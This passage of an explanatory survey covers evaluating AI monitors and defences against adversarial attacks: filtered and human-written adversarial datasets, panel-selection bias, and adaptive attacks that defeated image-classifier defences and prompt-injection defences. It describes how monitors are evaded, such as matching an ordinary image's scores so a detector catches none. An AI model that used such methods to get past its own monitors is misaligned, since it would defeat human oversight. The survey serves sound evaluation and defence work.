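| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the gaps between models change. Switching from ESIM's embeddings to BERT's lowered BERT's score by another 12.9 points and RoBERTa's by 7.5. Switching from BERT's embeddings to RoBERTa's lowered BERT's score by only 4.8 points and RoBERTa's by 8.8. RoBERTa therefore led BERT by 9.6 points with BERT's embeddings and by 5.6 with its own.

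The models in the table also trained on filtered data, so part of the drop in their scores comes from having less training data. That part is probably small, since training on an equally small random sample lowered their scores by only 2.7 to 4.3 points. People's scores fell too, by about ten points, so some of the removed items must have been easy for good reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge.

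### Writing items until the model fails

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of sentence task but had people write the items. A crowd worker received a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit the label. The target model then classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to 5 times in the project's first round and 10 times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement. The test sets contain only checked items that the target model got wrong.

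The target was BERT in round 1 and a group of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. The RoBERTa models differed only in their random seeds, and the software picked one at random for each attempt so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The next table compares BERT and RoBERTa after training on the same two ordinary datasets, SNLI and the more varied MNLI. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

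| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, no target model | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1, target BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, target RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, target RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

BERT's zero is not evidence of its ability, because the set consists entirely of its mistakes. RoBERTa's low scores in rounds 2 and 3 are more informative. The workers faced RoBERTa models trained on more data than the version in the table, so that version wasn't guaranteed to fail. It still did worse than guessing and worse than BERT, which it beat on ordinary items. The workers had evidently found weaknesses that RoBERTa models share.

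A third model, XLNet, also overtook RoBERTa on the later rounds, even after both had trained on all three. XLNet scored lower on MNLI (89.6% against 91.0%) and round 1 (67.6% against 73.8%), but higher on round 2 (50.7% against 48.9%) and round 3 (48.3% against 44.4%).

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used this method to build AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. Workers wrote a question about a passage and highlighted the answer, and the target model tried to find it. Each of three targets had its own set of questions: BERT, RoBERTa and an older model, BiDAF. Each original target has an exact-match score of zero on its own questions, so they retrained every model ten times with new seeds on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension dataset. These are the average shares of answers that matched exactly.

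| Questions written against | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | 56.7% | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| BiDAF | 11.6% | 46.4% | 48.9% |
| BERT | 8.6% | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| RoBERTa | 8.3% | 17.3% | 16.1% |

BERT is ahead of RoBERTa by 1.6 points on ordinary questions, behind by 6.9 on questions written against BERT, and ahead by 1.2 on questions written against RoBERTa. The last gap is small for a set of 1,000 questions, though RoBERTa is behind, as expected. Retrained copies of each target model got between 12% and 24% of the questions written against that model right, so the target's score of zero was partly due to chance in a single training run.

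A model's score on these tests depends on how strong the target model was, as well as on how similar the two models are. BiDAF did worse on questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF itself. Stronger targets led to questions that were harder for both models and people. At least one of three human checkers could answer 88.0% of the questions written against BiDAF, compared with 82.6% of those written against RoBERTa.

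### Eighteen filters and eighteen test-takers

Two or three target models aren't enough to show how stable a ranking is. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18, from a tiny model to large versions of DeBERTa, which was among the strongest of its kind. They used each model to filter MNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

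The researchers changed AFLite so that it filtered only the evaluation items and trained its linear classifiers only on training data. They got the embeddings by fine-tuning each model on a small part of the training data. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of all 18 models on the full training data and scored them on every filtered set, averaging over three runs of each step. When a model was scored on the set filtered with its own embeddings, those embeddings therefore came from a different fine-tuned copy of the same pretrained model.

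Stronger filters lowered almost every model's scores. On the full MNLI set, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking changed from one filter to the next on all four datasets, even excluding cases where the filter and the tested model shared a pretrained base. These ranking changes were largest on MNLI and SNLI with strong filters.

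Filtering a test with a model's own pretrained base never improved that model's rank. Nearly every model fell, often by several places, except the weakest, which already ranked at the bottom. On average, the filter also lowered scores more for models with the same base than for other models.

### Harder items or unfair ones?

Phang and colleagues also suggest that the unstable order may be due to chance. Stronger filters leave a larger share of items that no model can handle, and every model is close to guessing on those items. On MNLI and SNLI, where guessing gives 33%, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% under strong filters, so a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

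By a rough calculation, models with similar scores would often change places by chance, even if the filter were not biased against any of them. Eighteen models spread evenly over 10 points are about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained after filtering and two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.2 points. The top five models were within a point of each other on MNLI even before filtering.

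Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) provide some support for this reading in *How Robust are Model Rankings*. They kept every item in a set of film reviews, but gave more weight to the hard ones and took points off for wrong answers. That alone changed the rank of 8 of the 10 models they compared. Their main measure of difficulty used RoBERTa's embeddings, but they also found large changes with another measure, based on four simple classifiers.

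But chance can't easily explain why models fall in the ranking under their own filter. If the order were mostly noise, models in the lower half would tend to rise, and Phang and colleagues found none that did. The order also varied on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above guessing, although stronger models still tended to rank higher there. So guessing probably caused much of the general reshuffling on MNLI and SNLI, and shared pretraining probably caused many of the falls. A cleaner test would compare each model's rank under its own filter with its rank under an unrelated filter that is equally hard.

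### Disputed labels

A model can also be marked wrong on an item because the answer key is wrong. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation item, so Phang and colleagues could check how often they agreed with the official label. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set, 87.2% on the items left by the weakest filter, and 73.2% on those left by the strongest DeBERTa filter. Agreement was about 91% on the items that filters removed in their first pass, whichever model did the filtering. SNLI showed the same pattern.

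When a test keeps only the items a filter model gets wrong, a better filter leaves a larger share of mislabeled items. Suppose 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the model's answers to those items always count as errors. If the model gets 10% of the other items wrong, about a sixth of its apparent errors come from bad labels. If it gets only 2% of the others wrong, about half do. A high score on a test built from a very good model's errors may therefore mostly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

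The researchers couldn't tell how many of the disputed items were mislabelled, ambiguous or simply difficult. Disputed items can be worth keeping if the evaluator scores models against the whole spread of human answers. But if the evaluator counts only one answer per item as right, comparisons between models come to depend on the least reliable labels.

### When a panel votes

Newer benchmarks often filter items with a panel of models instead of a single model. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved and that meet other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. The panel's members may later be ranked on the items they helped select. Li (2026) proved in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a member's own vote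 can never raise its score on the items the panel keeps.

In this example, a panel of four models, A, B, C and D, keeps an item if at most one of them passes it. Comparing this panel with one in which an outside model, U, replaces A shows the effect of A's vote. The results in this table are invented.

| Item | Passes among B, C and D | A | U | Kept if A votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
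| 1 | 0 | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | fail | fail | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | fail | pass | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | pass | fail | no | yes |
| 5 | 1 | fail | fail | yes | yes |
| 6 | 2 | pass | fail | no | no |

Whether A or U votes matters only for items 3 and 4, where exactly one of the other three models passed and A and U disagree. A's vote keeps item 3 because A fails it, and removes item 4 because A passes it. When A votes, the benchmark consists of items 1, 2, 3 and 5, and A scores 25%. When U votes, it consists of items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and A scores 50%.

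This works for any panel and any threshold. If an item stays only because A voted, A must have failed it. If an item stays only because U voted instead, A must have passed it. Putting A on the panel therefore adds items that A fails and removes items that A passes, which can't raise its score. In symbols, let e be the number of items kept only when A votes and l the number kept only when U votes. Let N be the number of items kept when A votes, and let s and s′ be A's scores with and without its own vote. Then

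s′ − s = (e × s′ + l × (1 − s′)) / N

Every term on the right is zero or positive. In the example, e and l are both 1, s′ is 0.5 and N is 4, which gives 0.25, the gap between 50% and 25%.

The proof requires that the same answers be used to select the test items and to score the models, which makes it a special case of the circular analysis found in brain research. If A answers again and gives different answers, it may no longer fail every item that its earlier answers kept in the test. Evaluators then have to measure the size of the loss, and they can no longer be certain of its direction.

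### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from models with published results for every item. Li scored each panel member twice, once with an outside model replacing it and once with the same outside model replacing another member, and compared the two scores. On BigCodeBench, voting lowered a member's score by 4.07 points on an eight-model panel (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 4.37) and by 0.39 points on a 96-model panel. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

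On BigCodeBench, a member's penalty was roughly 35 points divided by the number of models in the panel. The penalty fell more slowly on MMLU as the panel grew. Larger panels helped less with related models. When Li replaced all the models that shared a member's ancestry, such as Llama or Qwen, the additional loss didn't shrink along with the member's own penalty. It stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU.

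BigCodeBench gives each task in two formats, a detailed code comment and a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li had panels of eight models vote using their answers to the first format, then scored the members on their answers to the second, which were not used in the selection. The members still lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. At other panel sizes, and with the formats swapped, the loss on the unused answers was also about a third of the loss on the answers used in the vote. So about two-thirds of the penalty was specific to those answers, and the rest remained when the models answered a different prompt.

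Some of the disadvantage also extended to related models. Li built pairs of eight-model panels that had similar average pass rates but a different mix of lines. One panel had four models from a single line, and the other had only one from that line. Models from that line that never voted did 0.66 points worse (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the tasks kept by the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect was statistically clear for six of the seven lines tested, all except Mistral. It was small, below the one point that Li had decided in advance to treat as material.

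### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

Random panels show what a filter can do. To study a filter used in practice, Li looked at the 6,580 of 14,042 original MMLU questions that were kept in MMLU-Pro. Four of the eight models on the filtering panel were from the Llama 2 line. The panel's votes aren't public, but results from older MMLU runs exist for five of the eight.

These five scored an average of 1.68 points lower on the surviving questions than their overall scores would predict, based on unrelated systems of similar ability. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, Llama-2-7b lost 2.02 and two others lost about one point each, while Yi-6B gained about a point. That gain doesn't contradict the proof, because these runs weren't the ones that voted. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options, the average loss was similar, at 1.57 points, but about one in seven random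 groups of unrelated systems did at least as badly.

Li then compared how 154 systems ranked on the surviving questions with how they ranked on the full set. The systems were the five panel members, 79 descendants of panel members and 70 unrelated systems. Li counted a pair as reversed only if the gap between the two systems was statistically significant on both sets of questions, after correcting for the large number of pairs. Of the 11,781 pairs, 36 reversed, and in each of these the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

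Many more pairs changed order without meeting that standard, and most of those changes look like noise. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full set of questions scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. To see how much of the reordering came from harder questions alone, Li compared the surviving questions with random subsets of the same size, matched by subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the right answer.

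| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | Changed order on surviving questions | Changed order on matched subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated systems | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| Two unrelated systems, each with at least 30% on the surviving questions | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| A descendant of Llama-2-7b and an unrelated system | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

The order of unrelated systems was about as stable as difficulty alone would predict, once systems near the guessing rate were excluded. But the descendants of Llama-2-7b changed places with unrelated systems at least seven times as often as they did in the matched subsets. We would expect this if the panel had selected questions that Llama 2 models tend to get wrong.

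This doesn't prove that the panel was responsible. People reviewed MMLU-Pro after the filter had run, and the published data don't show which questions they removed and which the filter removed. The matched subsets were also up to about two points easier than the surviving questions, and Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results. On BigCodeBench-Hard, Li found no reversals, and the number of pairs that changed order was within the range for random subsets.

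### From filtered items to tuned attacks

Some evaluators build attack sets for monitors by filtering, and Li's proof then applies directly. If four monitors score a pool of attacks and the evaluator keeps those that fewer than half of them flag, no monitor's own vote can raise its catch rate on the attacks that remain. The findings about relatives and disputed labels should also carry over, at least in direction. A monitor that shares a base model with half the panel is at a disadvantage, and the stronger the panel, the more carefully someone needs to check that the remaining attacks are still harmful. The warning about guessing also has a parallel when a filter leaves only attacks that nearly every monitor misses, because catch rates of 1% and 3% are then little evidence of which monitor is better.

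The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker rewrites the attacks, because the proof compares two selections from one fixed pool, and a search creates new attacks that differ for each target. The voice experiment has a counterexample that selecting from a fixed pool could not produce. With long audio filters, RawNet2 did better against attacks tuned on RawNet2 itself than against attacks tuned on AASIST, because the search against RawNet2 had gone badly.

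Li's numbers don't carry over either. A model with one vote in eight has limited influence on which items survive, and the filter can only select for weaknesses that already appear in the pool. When a single target model decides which items survive, the test contains only its failures and it scores zero, as BERT did in round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*. An attacker who tunes against one monitor can also exploit weaknesses that no ordinary case would reveal. In ASVspoof 5, one attack tuned this way lowered the AASIST baseline's performance by several times the largest penalty Li measured.

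Items that people write against a model are closer to tuned attacks than filtered items are, because the writers learn from each failed attempt. Collecting them also gives the writers' success rate, which filtering doesn't provide. Bartolo and colleagues' workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. In Nie and colleagues' study, 18.3% of the sentences written in round 1 fooled BERT and passed the human check. In round 2, 8.1% fooled RoBERTa and passed, even though the writers had twice as many tries per passage. RoBERTa was therefore harder to fool than BERT in both studies. The resulting test sets can't show this because they contain only the successful items.

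## Attacking every monitor afresh

If attacks tuned on one monitor make other monitors look better than they are, evaluators can try to correct this by tuning a new attack set on every monitor in the comparison, so that none benefits from being unlike the target. Image-classifier researchers made this their standard test between 2017 and 2020, and their results show that it still overstates robustness when the search for attacks is weak.

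### Why direct attacks should do the most damage

Suppose an evaluator starts with a fixed list of harmful cases. For each case, the attacker may produce any version within stated limits, such as any rewording that keeps a request harmful. In the worst case, monitor M catches a case only if it flags every allowed version. An attack tuned on another monitor T is one of those versions, so if M misses it, a perfect search against M would also have found a version that M misses. Therefore

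C(M, A*(M)) ≤ C(M, A(T, k))

where A*(M) is the attack set that a perfect search finds against M. The inequality holds for every T and every budget k, provided that the starting cases, the limits and M's threshold stay the same.

A monitor's score on transferred attacks is therefore an optimistic estimate of its worst-case performance, and the inequality doesn't show how optimistic. But a low score is conclusive evidence that the worst case is bad. If M catches only 30% of some transferred attacks, its worst-case catch rate can't be above 30%.

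A real search can miss the strongest attacks, so M's catch rate on A(M, k), the set found by a search with budget k, is also only an upper limit on its worst-case catch rate. This limit can be higher or lower than the one from attacks tuned on another monitor. In the voice experiment, for example, RawNet2 did better against long filters tuned on RawNet2 itself than against those tuned on AASIST.

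*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends combining attacks case by case, which gives a tighter upper limit on the worst-case catch rate. Suppose direct attacks get past a monitor on 30 of 100 cases and transferred attacks on 20, including 8 where the direct search had failed. The catch rates are 70% and 80%, so the direct attacks appear stronger, as expected. But 38 cases have a successful attack, so the worst-case catch rate is at most 62%, and the 8 extra cases prove that the direct search missed attacks that work.

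### Defences that only stopped the search

In research on image classifiers, a defence is a change to a classifier or its training meant to help it resist attacks. Defences are usually scored by accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right, which corresponds to a monitor's catch rate. In 2017, hardly any designers tuned attacks against their own defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tuned attacks against several detectors of altered images, alone and in combination, and defeated them all with small changes to the images. The combinations were not much harder to beat than the individual detectors.

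*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them relied on making the classifier's gradient useless to the attacker. Some used steps or rounding so that there was no gradient to follow, some added randomness, and others ran the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The classifier still had weaknesses, but the standard search, which follows the gradient, could no longer find them. Searches adapted to each defence completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. The researchers couldn't lower the published figures for the remaining two defences, which both relied on training with adversarial examples.

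One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. For example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers built a search for attacks on this format and trained the classifier on the attacks it found. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient, but used the real encoding to score the result.

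| Attack on the thermometer-encoded classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Direct, with the designers' search | 80% |
| Transferred from a classifier without the encoding | 67% |
| Direct, with the improved search | 30% |

The first two figures come from the designers' own evaluation. Transferred attacks lowered accuracy more than direct ones, so the direct search must have missed attacks, and 80% could not be the worst-case accuracy. The 67% was also far too high. A classifier trained on adversarial examples without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust, probably because the version with the encoding was trained on weak attacks.

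### Thirteen defences with their own direct attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a direct attack by their designers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and got past every one, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

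One of the 13 was a monitor in the sense used here. It added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the noise changed the classifier's scores too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either very close to the border between two classes or misclassified with abnormally high confidence, and both are easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17% for one version of the monitor and 10% for another. When they also accounted for the random noise while altering the images, detection fell to 0%, below the monitor's false alarm rate.

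Another defence combined several classifiers and trained them to disagree about the less likely answers. Its designers reported an accuracy of 48% under attack. They had used three nearly identical searches with only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search a little at a time:

| Cumulative change to the search | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
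| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of search on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that search | 0% |

The defence stayed the same throughout. Anyone who had stopped at one of the earlier rows could have published that figure as its robustness.

The table also shows the limits of a popular check. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves. Here, going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so the search would have passed that check with accuracy at 10%. But successful attacks existed on all the remaining images, and finding them took repeated attempts and another method. When a budget curve (the score plotted against the search budget) levels off, that search won't find more attacks, but others may still exist.

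### Four searches on one classifier

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which was meant to make direct attacks depend less on the skill of the person running them. AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the searches follow the gradients of different objectives, one looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and one makes random changes and uses only the classifier's scores.

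They tested 49 classifiers from published papers. All but one were less accurate than their designers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used a search that took far more computation, with 180 restarts.

The table gives the accuracy that each search left for four of the defences.

| Defence | Gradient, standard objective | Gradient, new objective | Smallest change | Random changes | All four combined | Designers' figure |
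|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different training objective | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

An evaluator who ran only the standard gradient search on the first defence would have thought the classifier nearly unbreakable, but two other searches fooled it on every image. No single search was best for all four defences. The searches gave much more similar results against adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks as they are found. This is some evidence that the searches were working properly.

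Fresh attacks also changed the ranking. By the designers' own figures, a method called adversarial interpolation training beat plain adversarial training by about 22 points (68.7% against 47.0%). Under AutoAttack, it lost by 7.5 points (36.5% against 44.0%). The designers got each of their figures from a direct attack or something close to it, so the main difference was how good their searches were.

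One cause of such failures is rounding. If a classifier gives the right answer a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the standard objective is so small that the computer stores it as zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided one such classifier's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, and the same search began to succeed. The same failure could occur with a monitor that gives almost every attack a suspicion score of 0.9999999. An evaluator with access to the raw score, before the monitor converts it to the range from 0 to 1, should tune attacks on that score instead.

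AutoAttack has limits too. It only partly succeeded on two of four defences that Tramèr and colleagues had broken by hand. One of the two, k-winners, switches off all but the strongest signals in each layer, so the classifier's scores jump about when the image changes slightly. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy, and a longer run of the random search left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues got accuracy down to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject attacks, as monitors do.

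The public leaderboard RobustBench deals with this by listing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. It covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Only a proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy under attack. One classifier of handwritten digits was proved to keep at least 93.32% accuracy on the test images under any allowed attack. Its designers' own attack had reduced its accuracy to 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so the true worst-case accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%. Such proofs usually require a network designed for the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues note that the proofs cover only the images tested.

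### Checks on a failed search

Without a proof, an evaluator can still look for results that would be impossible if the search were working. A larger attack budget should never raise the catch rate, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still make every smaller one. Direct attacks should do at least as much damage as transferred ones, and random changes shouldn't succeed where a guided search has failed. RawNet2's results violated the first two of these rules.

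For image classifiers, an attack with no limits must always succeed, because the attacker can turn any picture into plain grey. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined still had nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could make changes that large. Its designers had cited the drop in accuracy as the allowed changes grew as evidence of real robustness, but accuracy should have dropped to the level of guessing. The fault was a numerically unstable calculation, and after removing it the researchers cut accuracy at the normal limit from 57% to under 5%. This check is harder to use on monitors, because a request for help with fraud has to remain one, and a good monitor might recognise every version.

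An attack tuned to the defence should also do clearly better than one that ignores it. One defence blended each image with several others before classifying it. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under one that allowed for it, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought the results for the two attacks were suspiciously close. The designers had averaged the results of several failed attacks. Averaging the gradient at every step instead brought accuracy down to 43.9%, so the defence had added almost nothing.

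Another check is to run the search on a monitor already known to be weak. If the search fails there, its failure on a stronger monitor means little. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this checking with six tests of whether a gradient search has gone wrong, and tried them on more than 15 models in three fields. Passing every check is still not proof that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist.

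### Fixed and adapted prompt injections

The same problem has arisen with AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that many academic tests of defences use fixed attacks, although an attacker who knows the defence will probably tune attacks to get around it.

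He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured the difference for seven existing defences. For each one, they took the highest success rate of any fixed attack and the highest of any attack adapted to that defence. On the model Qwen3-4B, the average over the seven rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where lower is better for the defender:

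| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |

PIGuard looked far better than Sandwiching on fixed attacks but was far worse on adapted ones, even though Sandwiching only puts reminders around the material the agent reads. PromptGuard was no better than having no defence.

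However, the two columns come from different test cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases. Adapted attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen separately for each model from those where the undefended model had already proved vulnerable. This selection raises the rates in the second column. The undefended model's rate also rose by 11.3 points, although it had no defence for the attacks to get around, so a good part of the average 20-point rise may come from the choice of cases and the stronger searches. Those two factors can't explain PIGuard's 44-point rise. With 40 cases, each case counts for 2.5 points, so the gaps between MetaSecAlign, Sandwiching and MELON are one case each and could easily be chance.

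The search was also imperfect, which lowers the figures in the second column. He and colleagues picked the 40 cases because some fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model, so a perfect search would have succeeded on all 40 without a defence. The best of the six searches succeeded on 23. The rates for the defended models are probably below the worst case too, especially as each comes from a single search rather than from the best attack on each case.

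### Equal budgets and unequal effort

The same number of search steps can produce a much stronger attack against one monitor than another, so giving every monitor the same search budget may not make a comparison with fresh attacks fair. In the table for the combined classifiers, tripling the step size lowered accuracy by 22 points with the same number of steps. Croce and Hein also found that the standard search often stops improving after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

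The attack's objective also matters. Another of the 13 defences used one detector for each class of image and rejected an image if the detector for its predicted class was not confident enough. The designers' attack was designed to raise the scores of detectors for several wrong classes at once, although fooling one was enough. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, with the same limit on changes to the image. This cut accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another, both at a 5% false alarm rate.

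Fixing the amount of computing gives slow monitors an unfair advantage, because an attacker can usually wait. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% on the blending defence because it was slow to run, though they expected that more attempts would lower the figure. For a version of another defence that took about a second per image, they reused the best attack from a faster version without looking for a better one. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack isn't more robust than one that takes one second.

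It is therefore better to run each search until its budget curve levels off, and then try a different kind of search, than to stop every search after the same number of steps. Running searches this way still doesn't equalise human effort. Tramèr and colleagues believe that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for one defence. Nobody has a good way to check that the attacks on two monitors were equally clever. Designers who attack their own monitor also have less reason to persist than an outsider does.

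### Separate tests for separate monitors

When each monitor is attacked afresh, the monitors are scored on different attacks. If monitor A catches 60% of its attacks and monitor B catches 70% of its own, B may be better, or the search against B may have found weaker attacks. A search may also have to change the text more to get past a strict monitor, which could make the attacks less harmful. Raters should therefore check that the attacks in both sets are still harmful, without knowing which monitor each one was tuned against.

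If both searches start from the same harmful cases, the monitors still share part of a common test. The evaluator can then record whether the searches found a way past A, B, both or neither for each case, which is more informative than comparing two percentages. The evaluator can also run each monitor on the attacks found against all the monitors, and count a case as caught only if the monitor flags every version of it. This tests all the monitors on the same pool of attacks and partly compensates for a weak search.

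The pool still isn't entirely neutral. If the comparison includes three relatives of A and none of B, A is tested on its own attacks plus three more sets that probably work well against it, while only one set was tuned against anything like B. In effect, more search effort has gone into attacking A. More attacks can only bring A's score closer to its worst case, so each monitor's result is still a valid upper limit on its worst-case score, but the ranking may again depend on which monitors the evaluator included.

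### When a transferred score is the right one

A direct attack may also assume more access and more attempts than a real attacker would have. Fraudsters rarely have a copy of a bank's monitor, and if they need thousands of tries to get past it, the bank may close their account after three. Carlini and colleagues agree that a spam filter whose attackers can't see inside it needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system being tested for the worst case. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested whether defences that had failed against attackers with full access could still stop weaker ones. It covered nine defences, including some that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, and used attackers who lacked full access but still adapted to the defence.

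An attacker without inside access can still get feedback. Tramèr and colleagues note that searches using only the classifier's final decision can do as well as gradient searches if they run for long enough. For a monitor, that decision might just be whether a message got through. An operator who wants to rely on limited feedback should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the evaluator should give the direct search the same limit. A limit on queries to a live monitor is realistic, unlike a limit on the attacker's own computing.

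If attackers get no feedback, the transferred catch rate C(M, A(T, k)) is the right quantity, as long as they would really practise on T. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public detector and keeps its own version private. Attacks tuned on the public detector are then the most relevant test, and direct attacks would show what happens if the private version leaks. Attacks tuned on an unrelated detector would not test either case. If attackers could choose among several public detectors, the evaluator should tune attacks on each.

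This score is valid only while the monitor stays secret. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a small secret, such as a password. Carlini and colleagues say that such a secret must be impossible to extract through queries and easy for the defender to replace. A trained monitor meets neither condition well. An attacker can learn something about it from each verdict, and a replacement takes time to train. If the replacement starts from the same pretrained model, it will probably share many of the old monitor's weaknesses, as the reward models with the same pretraining did.

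## Repeated rounds of attack and repair

When attacks get past a monitor, the operator usually trains it on those attacks and deploys the new version. Attackers then look for ways past that version, and the cycle repeats. Each round produces a catch rate, but comparing these rates isn't enough to tell whether the monitor is improving, because both the monitor and the attacks change between rounds. A higher rate could mean a better monitor or weaker attacks, and an unchanged rate could mean that nothing changed or that both sides improved equally.

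The flat line is known as the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007), a thesis on simulated evolution, quotes an example from the biologists Dawkins and Krebs. Modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey, yet they might massacre Eocene prey. The same problem arises in computer science with coevolution, a way of training programs or simulated robots in which two competing populations adapt to each other.

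### What the current catch rate hides

In this invented example, two operators have each repaired their monitor twice. The bold figures are the results they saw at the time, when the newest monitor was tested against the newest attacks.

| Monitor | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator X, version 1 | **60%** | 40% | 20% |
| Operator X, version 2 | 80% | **60%** | 40% |
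| Operator X, version 3 | 95% | 80% | **60%** |
| Operator Y, version 1 | **60%** | 55% | 50% |
| Operator Y, version 2 | 45% | **70%** | 50% |
| Operator Y, version 3 | 30% | 40% | **80%** |

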